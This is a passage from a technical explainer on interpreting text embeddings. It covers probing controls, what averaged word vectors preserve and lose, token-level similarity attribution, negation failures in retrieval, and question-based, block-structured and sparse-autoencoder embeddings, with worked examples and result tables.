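So there is no general answer to how many dimensions a property takes up. A single GPT-2 dimension separates active from passive sentences, but passive sentences are also longer, so a dimension that tracked length could partly separate them too.

### Present or used

Even if a probe predicts tense from dimension 17 with 95% accuracy, the claim that the model represents tense there could still be wrong in two ways.

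The probe might have learned the task itself. A flexible enough classifier can memorise that "walked" and "sang" are past and "walks" is present, using the vector only to identify the word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give every word a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and train the same probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on tense and 93% on random labels, its selectivity is only 2 percentage points, and its high score is almost no evidence that the vectors encode tense.

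Karwa and Singh's unrelated sentences are a partial control. The classifier scored 52% on them, so it does not find differences where there are none. But this result doesn't rule out memorising in the other tasks, where a few words such as "not" or "could" recur in hundreds of pairs.

The second problem is that even a perfectly selective probe can find information in a coordinate that the model doesn't use. Suppose the first two coordinates of a vector both record tense, but the next layer uses only the first. A probe works equally well on either one, yet setting the second to zero doesn't change the model's output. Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov (2022) distinguish what a coordinate encodes from what the model uses, and test this by intervening on the coordinates. Karwa and Singh did not intervene, and list it as future work.

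Setting a coordinate to zero can also mislead, because in some models a very large coordinate affects all the others through normalisation. A fairer test changes the coordinates chosen for tense from their typical past values to their typical present values, then checks whether the model predicts "is" where it had predicted "was".

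## From word vectors to sentence vectors

Search engines and programs that sort reviews compare whole texts, so they need one vector per text. If that vector is an average of word vectors, any interpretation of the word vectors' dimensions applies exactly to the sentence vector too. Most current sentence embeddings come from transformers, which make it much harder to trace a similarity score back to words.

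### What an average preserves

Suppose one sentence has $m$ words with static vectors $a_1,\dots,a_m$, and another has $n$ words with vectors $b_1,\dots,b_n$. Multiplying out the dot product of the two averages gives

$$\Big(\frac1m\sum_i a_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\frac1n\sum_j b_j\Big)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_i\sum_j a_i\cdot b_j=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_i\sum_j\sum_k a_{ik}\,b_{jk}$$

If a sentence vector is the average of its word vectors, the dot product of two sentence vectors is the average of the dot products of all word pairs between the sentences. Each of those dot products is a sum over the dimensions. Cosine similarity divides the result by the product of the two sentence vectors' lengths, which leaves each term's share of the total unchanged.

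For example, take a space with one dimension for animals and one for rest. Let "cats" be (1, 0.2), "sleep" (0, 1), "dogs" (0.9, 0) and "nap" (0.1, 0.8). These are the terms for "cats sleep" and "dogs nap":

| Word pair | Animals | Rest | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats, dogs | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| cats, nap | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| sleep, dogs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sleep, nap | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average of the four | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

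The two averages are (0.5, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.4), and their dot product is also 0.49. The rows show which words made the sentences similar, and the columns show which properties did. With real vectors, the rows are still readable because they correspond to words, but the columns correspond to dimensions, which are hard to interpret in ordinary word2vec vectors.

Sparse word vectors with readable dimensions would make the columns useful too, but averaging the vectors removes much of the sparsity. In the 1,000-dimensional vectors of Murphy and colleagues, a word has about 51 active dimensions. If ten words used their dimensions independently, their average would have about 410 active dimensions.

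### Phrases that stay readable

An average of word vectors may be the wrong vector for a phrase such as "Air Canada", even if its dimensions are readable. Counting the words that appear near the whole phrase, as one does for a single word, can give a quite different vector.

Fyshe, Wehbe and colleagues (2015), in *A Compositional and Interpretable Semantic Space*, tried to bring the two kinds of vector closer together. They extended non-negative sparse embedding, the method behind Murphy and colleagues' vectors, so that it learns words and phrases jointly and adapts both to a chosen way of combining them. If that way is a weighted sum, the objective gets an extra charge of the form

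$$\lambda_c\sum_{p=(i,j)}\|A_p-(\alpha A_i+\beta A_j)\|^2$$

where $A_p$ is the sparse code of a phrase and $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the codes of its two words. The charge is zero when the phrase's code is exactly the weighted sum. *A Compositional and Interpretable Semantic Space* reports that the features still have an intuitive interpretation, which lets a reader explore what a phrase means and not only how close it is to other phrases.

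The training needs phrases that occur often enough to have counts of their own. Most sentences occur only once, so this approach can't check the sum of a whole sentence's word vectors. It can only train word vectors to add up well in short phrases, and the hope is that they also do so in longer ones.

### What an average loses

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average word vector, since addition ignores order. The word "not" moves the average a little, but by the same amount wherever it appears, so "the food was not expensive and it was good" has the same vector as "the food was expensive and it was not good".

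A transformer can tell these apart, because its vector for "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. Many sentence encoders still average the token vectors of the last layer, which is called mean pooling, so the formula above holds for them too. But the term for "good" and "tasty" now compares two vectors that each contain information from their whole sentence, so a large value doesn't mean that those two words made the sentences similar.

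### Probing whole sentences

Even if nobody can read a sentence vector directly, researchers can test what it contains. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues trained classifiers on the vectors of Wikipedia sentences to predict how long a sentence was, whether it contained a given word, and which of two given words came first. They compared averaged word2vec vectors with those of an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and updates a running state. They had trained the LSTM to compress a sentence into a vector from which a second network could reproduce the sentence.

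The averages reached 70% on word order, against 50% for guessing and 91% for the best LSTM, which is surprising because an average contains no order. To find out why, Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and gave the classifier only the two words. Accuracy dropped by only about 3 percentage points, which means the classifier had mostly learned which English words tend to come early. When they shuffled the words of every sentence, accuracy fell to chance for the averages but dropped little for the LSTM.

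Averages also predicted sentence length with 45 to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common of the eight length ranges. This information is in the vector itself, because averaging more words tends to give a shorter vector. If $n$ word vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their average has length $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.45 for five words and 0.18 for thirty. Replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the accuracy, which fits this explanation. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length, so this clue has no effect on it.

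Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, extended the approach to ten tasks, with 100,000 training sentences each. These are the results for averaged fastText vectors and for one kind of LSTM, both with random weights and after training to translate English into French:

| Task | Guessing | Average | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM | Estimated ceiling |
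|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| One word replaced by an odd one? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
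| Two clauses swapped? | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

(The ceiling for tense is the share of 200 sentences that the automatic labelling got right, so it could easily be off by five points.)

Averaged word vectors fail where word order matters, as expected. Yet they score 89.1% on identifying the main verb's tense, even though an average can't mark which verb is the main one. Conneau and colleagues point out that it rarely has to, because the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences. A reader who saw only the score could easily conclude that the average records the grammar of the main clause, when it actually tracks the most common tense in the sentence.

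The untrained LSTM is more troubling because it matches the trained one at spotting an odd word, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful" (the original had "ploy"). Its random weights mix the fastText vectors in a way that depends on their order, which evidently preserves enough information for a classifier to use. But the untrained version labelled 83% of a sample of sentences as altered, while people tended to accept them, so its judgments did not match theirs. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence about what an encoder learned from training, unless researchers have also probed the untrained encoder. This control complements the tasks with random labels, which test whether the probe has memorised the answers.

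Conneau and colleagues also checked which of these abilities correlated with success at practical tasks such as judging sentiment or similarity. Across more than 40 kinds of sentence embedding, only the ability to identify which words a sentence contains correlated with success on every task. At least for the models and tests of that time, information about a sentence's words was very useful for these tasks.

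Both studies probe the whole vector, using classifiers that can combine all its numbers non-linearly. A high score for tense shows that the vector contains the information, but not which dimension or direction encodes it.

### Matching token by token

Another approach starts from the similarity score and identifies which words produced it. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into three groups: those that train the space so that its parts have a meaning, those that compare two sets of vectors instead of two single vectors, and those that attribute a finished score to the input.

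The best-known comparison of sets is ColBERT, a search method that keeps a vector for every token. For each token of the query, it finds the most similar token in the document, and it adds up these best matches:

$$s(a,b)=\sum_i\max_j\cos(a_i,b_j)$$

BERTScore, which people use to grade machine translations, applies the same matching in both directions. It averages the best matches in each direction, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For "cats sleep" and "dogs nap", both methods keep the dot products from the table above for "cats" and "dogs" (0.90) and for "sleep" and "nap" (0.80), and drop the other two pairs.

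A user can see which tokens the method matched. Without averaging, the encoder also doesn't have to compress a passage into one vector, as *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) points out. But keeping only the best match discards information. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) examined queries for which a ColBERT-style model failed to rank the right document in its top ten. In one collection, beyond the strongest matches, the right document's token similarities were higher than those of the top wrong document.

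Opitz and colleagues warn that two token vectors can match even when the input words do not. In "the steep bank", the vector at "bank" also contains information from "steep", so it might match "cliff" mainly because of "steep". The display would still draw a line from "bank" to "cliff".

Vasileiou and Eberle (2024), in *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, measured how misleading it can be to explain a sentence similarity score by comparing token vectors. They trained a BERT model to output the number of nouns that two sentences share, so the correct explanation was known to be the pairs of identical nouns. On new sentences, the model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the true counts. The table of similarities between token vectors also highlighted identical words that weren't nouns, so its average cosine similarity with the table of true matches was only 0.67. Their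 own method, which traces the score back to the input, reached 0.81.

### Tracing a score to pairs of words

Explanations of a classifier usually give each input word a number, such as how much "dreadful" lowers a review's predicted rating. This doesn't work for the similarity of two sentences, because "coffee" in one raises the score only if the other has something to do with coffee. If each sentence were a single number and the score were their product, 2 and 3 would score 6. If both numbers started at zero, changing only one would leave the score at zero, so all 6 points come from the two numbers together.

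Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, derived a way to divide the score among such pairs. (A Siamese encoder is one that processes both texts with the same network.) Let $a$ be all the numbers that enter the encoder for one sentence and $e(a)$ the resulting sentence vector. The method needs a neutral input $r$ with $e(r)=0$. It moves in a straight line from $r$ to $a$, and at each point measures how sensitive every output number is to every input number. The average of these sensitivities is a matrix $J_a$, the integrated Jacobian, and calculus guarantees that

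$$e(a)=J_a\,(a-r_a)$$

The averaging matters because the network isn't linear. If the encoder squared a single number, its sensitivity at $x$ would be $2x$. Between 0 and 3 the sensitivity averages 3, and multiplying that by the input, 3, gives the right output, 9. Using the sensitivity at the end point, 6, would give 18.

Doing the same for the other sentence and taking the dot product gives

$$e(a)\cdot e(b)=\sum_{i,j}(a-r_a)_i\,(J_a^{T}J_b)_{ij}\,(b-r_b)_j$$

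Each term corresponds to a pair of input numbers, one from each sentence. Adding up the terms for each pair of tokens gives a table like the one for "cats sleep" and "dogs nap", and the table's entries add up exactly to the score.

Making the attributions exact requires changing the model, which lowers its performance. No natural input has a vector of zero, so Möller and colleagues use a row of blank padding tokens as $r$ and subtract its vector from all the others. They also replace the cosine with a plain dot product, since a vector of zeros has no direction. Both changes require retraining the model. For their best model, the correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9, a drop they consider modest. But both figures use the cosine, while the attributions explain the dot product, for which the retrained model scored 82.6. A later version of the method works on unmodified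 models but is only approximate.

A computer also has to approximate the continuous path with a finite number of steps. For vectors at layer 9 of the best model, 50 steps gave an average error of 0.005. Layer 7 took 1,000 steps, and for the earliest layers the errors had not begun to shrink after 2,500. (A model based on RoBERTa did better, with an error of about 0.01 even for the input itself.) In practice, the best model's output can be traced back only to about layer 7, where each token's vector already reflects much of its context. Token matching has the same problem a few layers later.

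Vasileiou and Eberle's method is BiLRP, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced. It doesn't use a path. For each dimension $m$ of the sentence vector, it passes the value back through the network layer by layer, and every neuron divides what it receives among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. This gives each token a relevance $R_m$, and the score for a pair of tokens is

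$$\sum_m R_m(\text{token in }a)\;R_m(\text{token in }b)$$

BiLRP splits a transformer's similarity score by word pair and by dimension, as the simple formula does for averaged word vectors. Because the dimensions have no names, people add up each pair's scores across dimensions before looking at the result. The pair scores add up to nearly the whole similarity score, and the rest comes from constants inside the network that can't be attributed to any input.

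Both methods need a backward pass for every dimension of both vectors, so two 768-dimensional vectors require 1,536 passes. Vasileiou and Eberle needed about two minutes per pair of sentences on an older graphics card, though one can reuse a sentence's results in other pairs. For encoders that compare images with text, *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) scores pairs by hiding parts of the inputs and recording how the similarity changes.

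The guarantee covers only the total, and infinitely many tables add up to 0.82, including one that divides it equally among all pairs. A different neutral input would generally give a different table. Opitz and colleagues conclude that none of these explanations is the single correct one, and suggest treating each as independent evidence about how a model behaves.

### Shared nouns

On this reading, the evidence about nouns is fairly consistent. Vasileiou and Eberle added up the scores by part of speech over 1,379 pairs of sentences. In SBERT, a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, noun-noun and noun-verb pairs were among the largest contributors. In an ordinary BERT with mean pooling, the largest contribution came from matching the two sentences' end markers. Every sentence has that marker, so the match carries no information about meaning. This BERT's scores had a correlation of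 0.47 with human ratings, compared with 0.85 for SBERT.

Möller and colleagues also found that nouns and verbs dominate the largest attributions. On average, the top 5% of token pairs accounted for 77% of the score, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points because large positive and negative terms often cancel. Getting reliably within about 5% of the score requires including at least 78% of the pairs. A picture that highlights only the three or four strongest matches can therefore be quite misleading about the total score.

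Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, came to a similar result without using attribution methods. They built sentences from fixed patterns and varied one part at a time. Similarity depended more on whether two sentences had the same participant nouns than on whether they had the same verb, and hardly at all on which noun had which role. A transformer can represent the difference between a dog biting a man and a man biting a dog, but that difference has little effect on these encoders' similarity scores.

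### Negation

Möller and colleagues give one encouraging example, in which their model matched "not … good" in one sentence about coffee with "bad" in another. Larger tests are much less favourable.

Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023), in *NevIR*, built a test from pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as a box being locked or unlocked. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document, and a system scores only if it ranks the right document first for both. van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer systems. Some of their results:

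| System | How it compares texts | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | | 25% |
| TF-IDF | weighted word counts | 2.0% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | one vector per text | 8.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | one vector per text | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B | one vector per text | 39.0% |
| ColBERTv2 | token matching | 12.8% |
| ColBERTv1 | token matching | 19.8% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | reads query and document together | 65.2% |
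| o3-mini | language model that ranks a list | 77.3% |
| People | | 100% |

A system that ignores negation should score below 25%, the score expected from random guessing. It prefers the same document for both queries, so it always gets exactly one right and fails the pair. Random guessing sometimes picks a different document for each query, so it gets some pairs right.

Token matching doesn't help much, even though it keeps a vector for every token. The systems that perform well process the query and the document together, so they don't have to store a document's meaning before the query arrives. They are too slow to run on every document in a large collection, so people usually use them to reorder the results of a faster search.

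Training on negation helps models handle it but can harm ordinary search. After training on NevIR's own examples, one single-vector model rose from 11.1% to 50.1% on NevIR. But its score on ordinary search, the average of one divided by the rank of the first right answer, was only 0.06. When van den Elsen and colleagues used both tests to decide when to stop training, the same model scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on ordinary search. The improvement did not carry over to queries that exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips. Only a model that reads the query and the document together improved on one kind of negation after training on the other. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trained encoders on contrasting sentences written by a language model and found that the variety of the examples matters more than their number.

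*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) tested whether the vectors lack negation or the similarity score fails to use it. For encoders that match text with images, it subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X". The difference was about 31% as long as the vectors themselves, and it pointed in a similar direction for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62. So the vectors do encode negation, roughly along one direction. But if a shift of that size were at right angles to the original vector, the cosine between "X" and "not X" would still be about 0.96. Negation will hardly change a score that adds up all the directions, but a classifier trained to use this one direction could detect it.

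A direction for "not" doesn't show which word the "not" applies to. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) studied two models that match text with audio. In both, the vector of a negated description was at least as close to its opposite's vector as to a paraphrase's. When the negation moved from one sound in the description to another, the vectors of the two versions had a similarity of 0.90 in the larger model, WAVE-7B. Similarly, an average of word vectors doesn't show whether the food was not expensive or not good.

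## Sentence embeddings whose dimensions have names

Some recent methods build a text's vector by asking a language model a fixed list of yes/no questions about the text, such as "Does this review call the food expensive?" They record each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, so every dimension has a question as its name.

Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, illustrate the idea with three questions and the first of these texts:

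| Text | About health? | About politics? | Describes research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study shows that exercise is good for health. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parliament debates a study of hospital waiting times. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The minister resigned on Friday. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A study shows that exercise is bad for health. | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Since every coordinate is 0 or 1, the dot product of two texts' embeddings is the number of questions answered "yes" for both. The first two texts are both about health and both describe research, so they share two "yes" answers and their cosine is $2/\sqrt{2\times3}$, or 0.82. The first and third share none, so their cosine is 0. The first and last texts contradict each other but have a cosine of 1, because the list has no question about whether exercise helps. A longer list would fix this only if it included that question.

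### Questions that predict brain activity

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) call their version QA-Emb in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*. They tested it mainly on brain recordings from three people who listened to more than 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in small regions of the brain. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the input mention time?", and two smaller language models answered them for every stretch of ten words. A linear formula then predicted the brain activity from the answers.

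The correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.116. Such recordings are noisy, so every method scores low. QA-Emb did 5% better than BERT's vectors and 7% worse than the best vectors from Meta's LLaMA models. It also beat Eng1000, a set of count-based vectors with one coordinate for each of 985 context words. Benara and colleagues report a 26% gain over Eng1000, although the averages in one of their tables, 0.114 and 0.097, give about 18%. For one listener, QA-Emb with only 29 questions, which a person can read in a minute or two, scored 0.122, compared with 0.118 for Eng1000.

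The follow-up paper *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) selected 35 questions from 606. Across eight people, these questions predicted brain activity 12.0% better than LLaMA's vectors did. When only about 75 minutes of recordings were available for training, the lead over the best alternative grew to 43.4%. A model with 35 inputs has few weights to estimate, which probably explains much of the lead when data are scarce.

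Singh and colleagues also tested whether the names were accurate. If a brain region has a large weight for "Does the input mention a specific location?", it should respond to new text about locations. They wrote stories in which each paragraph emphasised one of the 35 questions, and played them to one of the listeners. The responses correlated with the weights for 33 of the 35 questions. The average correlation was only 0.16 over the whole cortex, but 0.43 in the 1% of regions that the model predicted best. Few labels in this field have been tested on text written for the purpose.

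QA-Emb did much worse at search. With 2,000 questions, it had a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right document) of 0.45 on a small test. BM25, an old formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, scored 0.77, and the two combined scored 0.80.

A dimension's name is also only as reliable as the language model's answers to its question. Benara and colleagues tested several language models on 54 sets of labelled texts. Average accuracy was fairly high, but it was close to chance for the question "Is the input about math research?" The models usually answered "yes" for texts that should have got a "no", because those texts came from fields such as chemistry and were full of numbers and formulas.

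### Questions that tell similar texts apart

A language model asked for questions about a collection of texts tends to write general ones, which get a "yes" for almost everything. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, designed a method called CQG-MBQA to get more specific ones:

1. An ordinary dense encoder, UAE-Large-V1, turns 6.8 million texts into vectors, and a clustering program divides them into 5,000 groups.
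2. For each group, GPT-4o-mini reads six texts from it, 18 from the nearest groups and 18 from elsewhere. It writes ten questions that should get a "yes" for the first six and a "no" for the other 36.
3. GPT-4o-mini answers each question for ten more texts, five from the group and five from outside. The program keeps the best four questions per group at most and drops near-duplicates.

The third step scores a question by the share of "yes" answers inside the group minus the share outside. Suppose the group is whales and dolphins, and the animals outside it are sharks, rays, giraffes, deer, eagles and hawks. "Does it live in water?" gets a "yes" for everything in the group, but also for sharks and rays, two of the six outside it, so it scores 1 − 0.33, or 0.67. "Is it a mammal?" also scores 0.67, because giraffes and deer are mammals too. "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?"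 scores 1, because it gets a "yes" for whales and dolphins and for none of the others.

This left 9,614 questions. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini write about 10,700 questions without the contrasting texts. Two texts in a similarity test shared 449 "yes" answers on average with the contrastive questions and 1,467 with the others. Similarity scores from the contrastive questions also agreed much better with human ratings (77.6 against 65.2). Fewer shared answers make it easier to see why two sentences are similar, but 449 is still too many to read through.

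At 2024 prices, having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million passages in a standard search collection would have cost about $245,000. Sun and colleagues therefore asked it about only 1,000 texts per question and used the answers to train a small network, called a head, for each question. Each head takes a text's dense vector from UAE-Large-V1 and outputs the probability that the answer is yes. Training the heads and encoding the whole collection cost about $41.

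### Answers read from a dense vector

That saving brings back much of the original problem, because the heads take only the encoder's dense vector as input, not the text. Two texts with the same vector get the same answers to all 9,614 questions. Single-vector encoders are poor at separating a locked box from an unlocked one, and a head for "Is the box locked?" has no other information about the text. The clusters come from the same encoder, so the method is also unlikely to produce a question about a distinction that the encoder misses.

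A head can use information that barely affects cosine similarity, such as the direction for negation in encoders that match text with images, so the objection is weaker than it may look. A head can't recover information missing from the vector, but it may weight the information that is there differently from the cosine.

Each head is a probe, and it can learn something other than its question. Half its training texts come from the cluster for which GPT-4o-mini wrote the question, so a head could score well by recognising that cluster. Sun and colleagues report that the heads' answers to held-out texts match GPT-4o-mini's 96% of the time, but always answering "no" would match 88% of the time. A reader sees only the "yes" answers, and only 74% of those match GPT-4o-mini's.

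When GPT-4o-mini's answer is "no", a head outputs "yes" about 4% of the time. Over 9,614 questions, that rate would produce nearly 400 wrong "yes" answers per text. The real number is probably lower, because most of the labelled texts came from the question's own cluster or its neighbours, where mistakes are easier to make. Still, some published answers look doubtful. For the search query "what level is blood pressure too low", Oda and colleagues, who use the same kind of heads, show a "yes" to the question "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?"

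The original QA-Emb avoids this, because the language model reads the text. Benara and colleagues also trained a version that needs less computation, in which a single RoBERTa model answers all 674 questions at once. It matched the original answers only 88.5% of the time, so a person who reads a single answer may be misled. Its predictions of brain responses were still almost as good (0.111 against 0.114), because each prediction combines many answers and the errors partly cancel.

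### How close to ordinary embeddings?

Sun and colleagues say their embeddings are comparable in quality to many advanced black-box models. In their survey, however, Opitz and colleagues judge that question-based methods do not yet fully match standard embedding models, probably because it is hard to find questions that suit every kind of text. They also note that the comparisons are mostly with weak baselines such as word counts.

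The last remark is a little unfair to Sun and colleagues, whose tables include strong encoders. They even include UAE-Large-V1, under the name AnglE, so one can see directly what the questions cost. These are averages over seven similarity tests, seven clustering tests and six search tests, each on a scale up to 100:

| | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-Large-V1, used directly | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
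| all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a small dense encoder | 80.0 | 38.9 | 48.3 |
| CQG-MBQA | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 62.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| BM25 | | | 43.2 |

On similarity, CQG-MBQA scores close to the small encoder and far above averaged word vectors, so "comparable to many" is fair there. But turning UAE-Large-V1's vectors into answers lowers the similarity score by about eight points, the clustering score by nearly seven points and the search score by almost half, so the survey's verdict fits these numbers better.

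Search probably suffers most because the questions are made to separate one cluster of texts from another. With 6.8 million texts in 5,000 clusters, the average cluster holds about 1,360 texts, and someone searching for one document needs to tell it apart from others on the same subject. BM25 can do that with rare words, and its dimensions also have names, since each one is a word.

### General questions in place of detailed ones

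Oda and colleagues tried to shorten the list a person has to read. They split the same 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each of those into five, and repeated this twice more. Contrastive questions for the clusters at each level gave four sets, from general to detailed:

| Level | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
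| 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |

Level 4 has four times as many questions as level 3 but scores only half a point higher on similarity and about one point higher on clustering, while the number of shared "yes" answers rises steeply. Oda and colleagues therefore recommend level 3. The extra questions improve search by four points, however, so the best level depends on the task. Even the 213 general questions do better on similarity than averaged GloVe vectors, but they are almost useless for search.

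The hierarchy also lets the program compute similarity from detailed questions but show the reader general ones. It turns each detailed question into a statement and uses another model to find which statement at the level above follows from it. A "yes" to a question about a species of fly can then appear as a "yes" to one about insects. Several detailed questions often have the same general replacement, so the list gets shorter while the task scores do not change. The reduction is largest at the deepest level, where the lists are longest.

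Some of the replacements change the meaning. The same model that paired the statements also judged whether the detailed one implied the general one, and for many pairs of levels it judged that this held in a little over two-thirds of cases. In the blood pressure example, the program replaces "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" with "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", but a history lesson can be educational without mentioning anatomy. The shorter list also no longer shows which detailed questions raised the score.

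General questions can also work better than the same number of detailed ones. Oda and colleagues compared the general questions with equally large random samples of detailed questions. When a head needed at least 70% confidence to answer "yes", the general questions did better, because most detailed questions got a "no" for every text. At a threshold of 30%, there was little difference. They measured the reader's effort only by counting questions and have not yet tested whether people understand the shorter lists better.

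### Blocks for negation and number

*SBERT studies Meaning Representations* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) names groups of dimensions rather than every dimension. It divides a sentence vector into blocks, each for one aspect of meaning, such as negation, quantity or semantic roles (who did what to whom), and calls the result S3BERT.

The training signal comes from Abstract Meaning Representation, a way of writing a sentence's meaning as a graph. A program compares the parts of two sentences' graphs that concern one aspect, such as negation, and scores how well they match. Training adjusts the encoder until the similarity between the two sentences' negation blocks is close to that score. Another block holds whatever the named aspects leave out, and a penalty keeps the overall similarity near that of the original SBERT. Opitz and Frank report that accuracy did not drop.

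The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the dot products of their blocks, so one can see which aspects raise the similarity score and which lower it. For example, "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" have a similarity of 0.76. Their matching concepts raise the score, and their different quantities lower it.

The individual dimensions within a block still can't be interpreted, for the same reason as in word2vec. Training uses a block only through similarities, and rotating the block for all sentences leaves those unchanged. Suppose the negation block has two dimensions, with "It rained" at (1, 0) and "It did not rain" at (0, 1), so their dot product is 0. Rotating both by 45 degrees moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is still 0, but the second coordinate is now the same for both. So to tell from its block whether a sentence contains a negation,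 one has to compare the block with that of a sentence for which the answer is known.

### Eight senses for each token

A plain average of word vectors has one great advantage: its similarity scores split exactly into contributions from pairs of words. Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, recover this property in an encoder that takes account of context. Every token in the vocabulary has eight fixed vectors, called senses, which are the same in every sentence. A transformer reads the sentence and decides only how much weight each sense gets. The vector at position $i$ is

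$$o_i=\sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{8}\alpha_{\ell ij}\,c(x_j)_\ell$$

where $c(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the token at position $j$, and the weights $\alpha$ are never negative. Averaging over the $n$ positions gives the sentence vector

$$s=\sum_j\sum_{\ell=1}^{8}w_{j\ell}\,c(x_j)_\ell,\qquad w_{j\ell}=\frac1n\sum_i\alpha_{\ell ij}$$

The sentence vector is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, so the dot product of two sentence vectors is a sum of terms, one for each pair of senses. Neighbouring words can change only the weights, whereas in an ordinary transformer they change the vector at "bank" itself. But the formula doesn't explain why the transformer produced those weights.

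Anand and colleagues tested iBERT on writing style, against a BERT that they trained on the same text. They trained both models further, either on synthetic examples of particular styles or on posts by the same Reddit authors. Besides the version that blends the senses, they tried one that keeps only the strongest sense in each text:

| Training and test | BERT | iBERT, blended | iBERT, strongest sense |
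|---|---|---|---|
| Styles: identify the style (%) | 31.6 | 38.3 | 28.5 |
| Styles: choose between two opposites, such as formal and informal (%) | 91.5 | 92.8 | 88.7 |
| Styles: same author or not (AUC × 100) | 60.6 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| Authors: identify the style (%) | 27.1 | 28.1 | 25.9 |
| Authors: choose between two opposites (%) | 27.5 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

After training on styles, the blended version is better at identifying them and slightly worse at recognising authors. Neither model is good at recognising authors, a test on which guessing scores 50. Keeping a single sense would make the vector easier to read, but it lowers the score on the first test by almost ten points.

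In the last row, iBERT's 7.4% means that it chose the wrong option nearly every time, since guessing between two options would give 50%. It was presumably following content, even more consistently than BERT. Anand and colleagues suggest instead that BERT does better there because it uses topic as a stand-in for style, while iBERT separates the two. But a model that had only failed to learn style should score near 50%.

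The senses have numbers rather than names. Anand and colleagues work out what each sense does by probing it for traits such as emoji use and sarcasm, or by removing it. The tests cover 45 groups of styles and there are only eight senses, so some senses must be used for several styles.

### Sparse autoencoders on finished vectors

Sparse autoencoders learn a dictionary of directions from existing sentence vectors, without needing a list of questions or aspects, and a language model then labels the directions. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) use one in *Xetrieval* to explain why a search system matched a document to a query. They found that listing the features active in both vectors tends to give a vague explanation. For a question about Karl Marx's account of profit and a passage about surplus value, a standard autoencoder gave two shared features, labelled "Economic theory explanations with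 conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts".

Xetrieval tries to bring out more specific features. A language model wrote a summary, a description of purpose, and a set of questions and answers for each of 11,796 documents from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The search system's own encoder turned each of these texts into a vector. A small network for each kind of text then learned to predict its vector from the original document's vector, so the language model doesn't have to write anything to explain a new match. The autoencoder trained on all these kinds of vectors together, along with query vectors. Xetrieval counts a feature as shared if it is active in the query and in any of the document's four vectors, the original or the three predictions.

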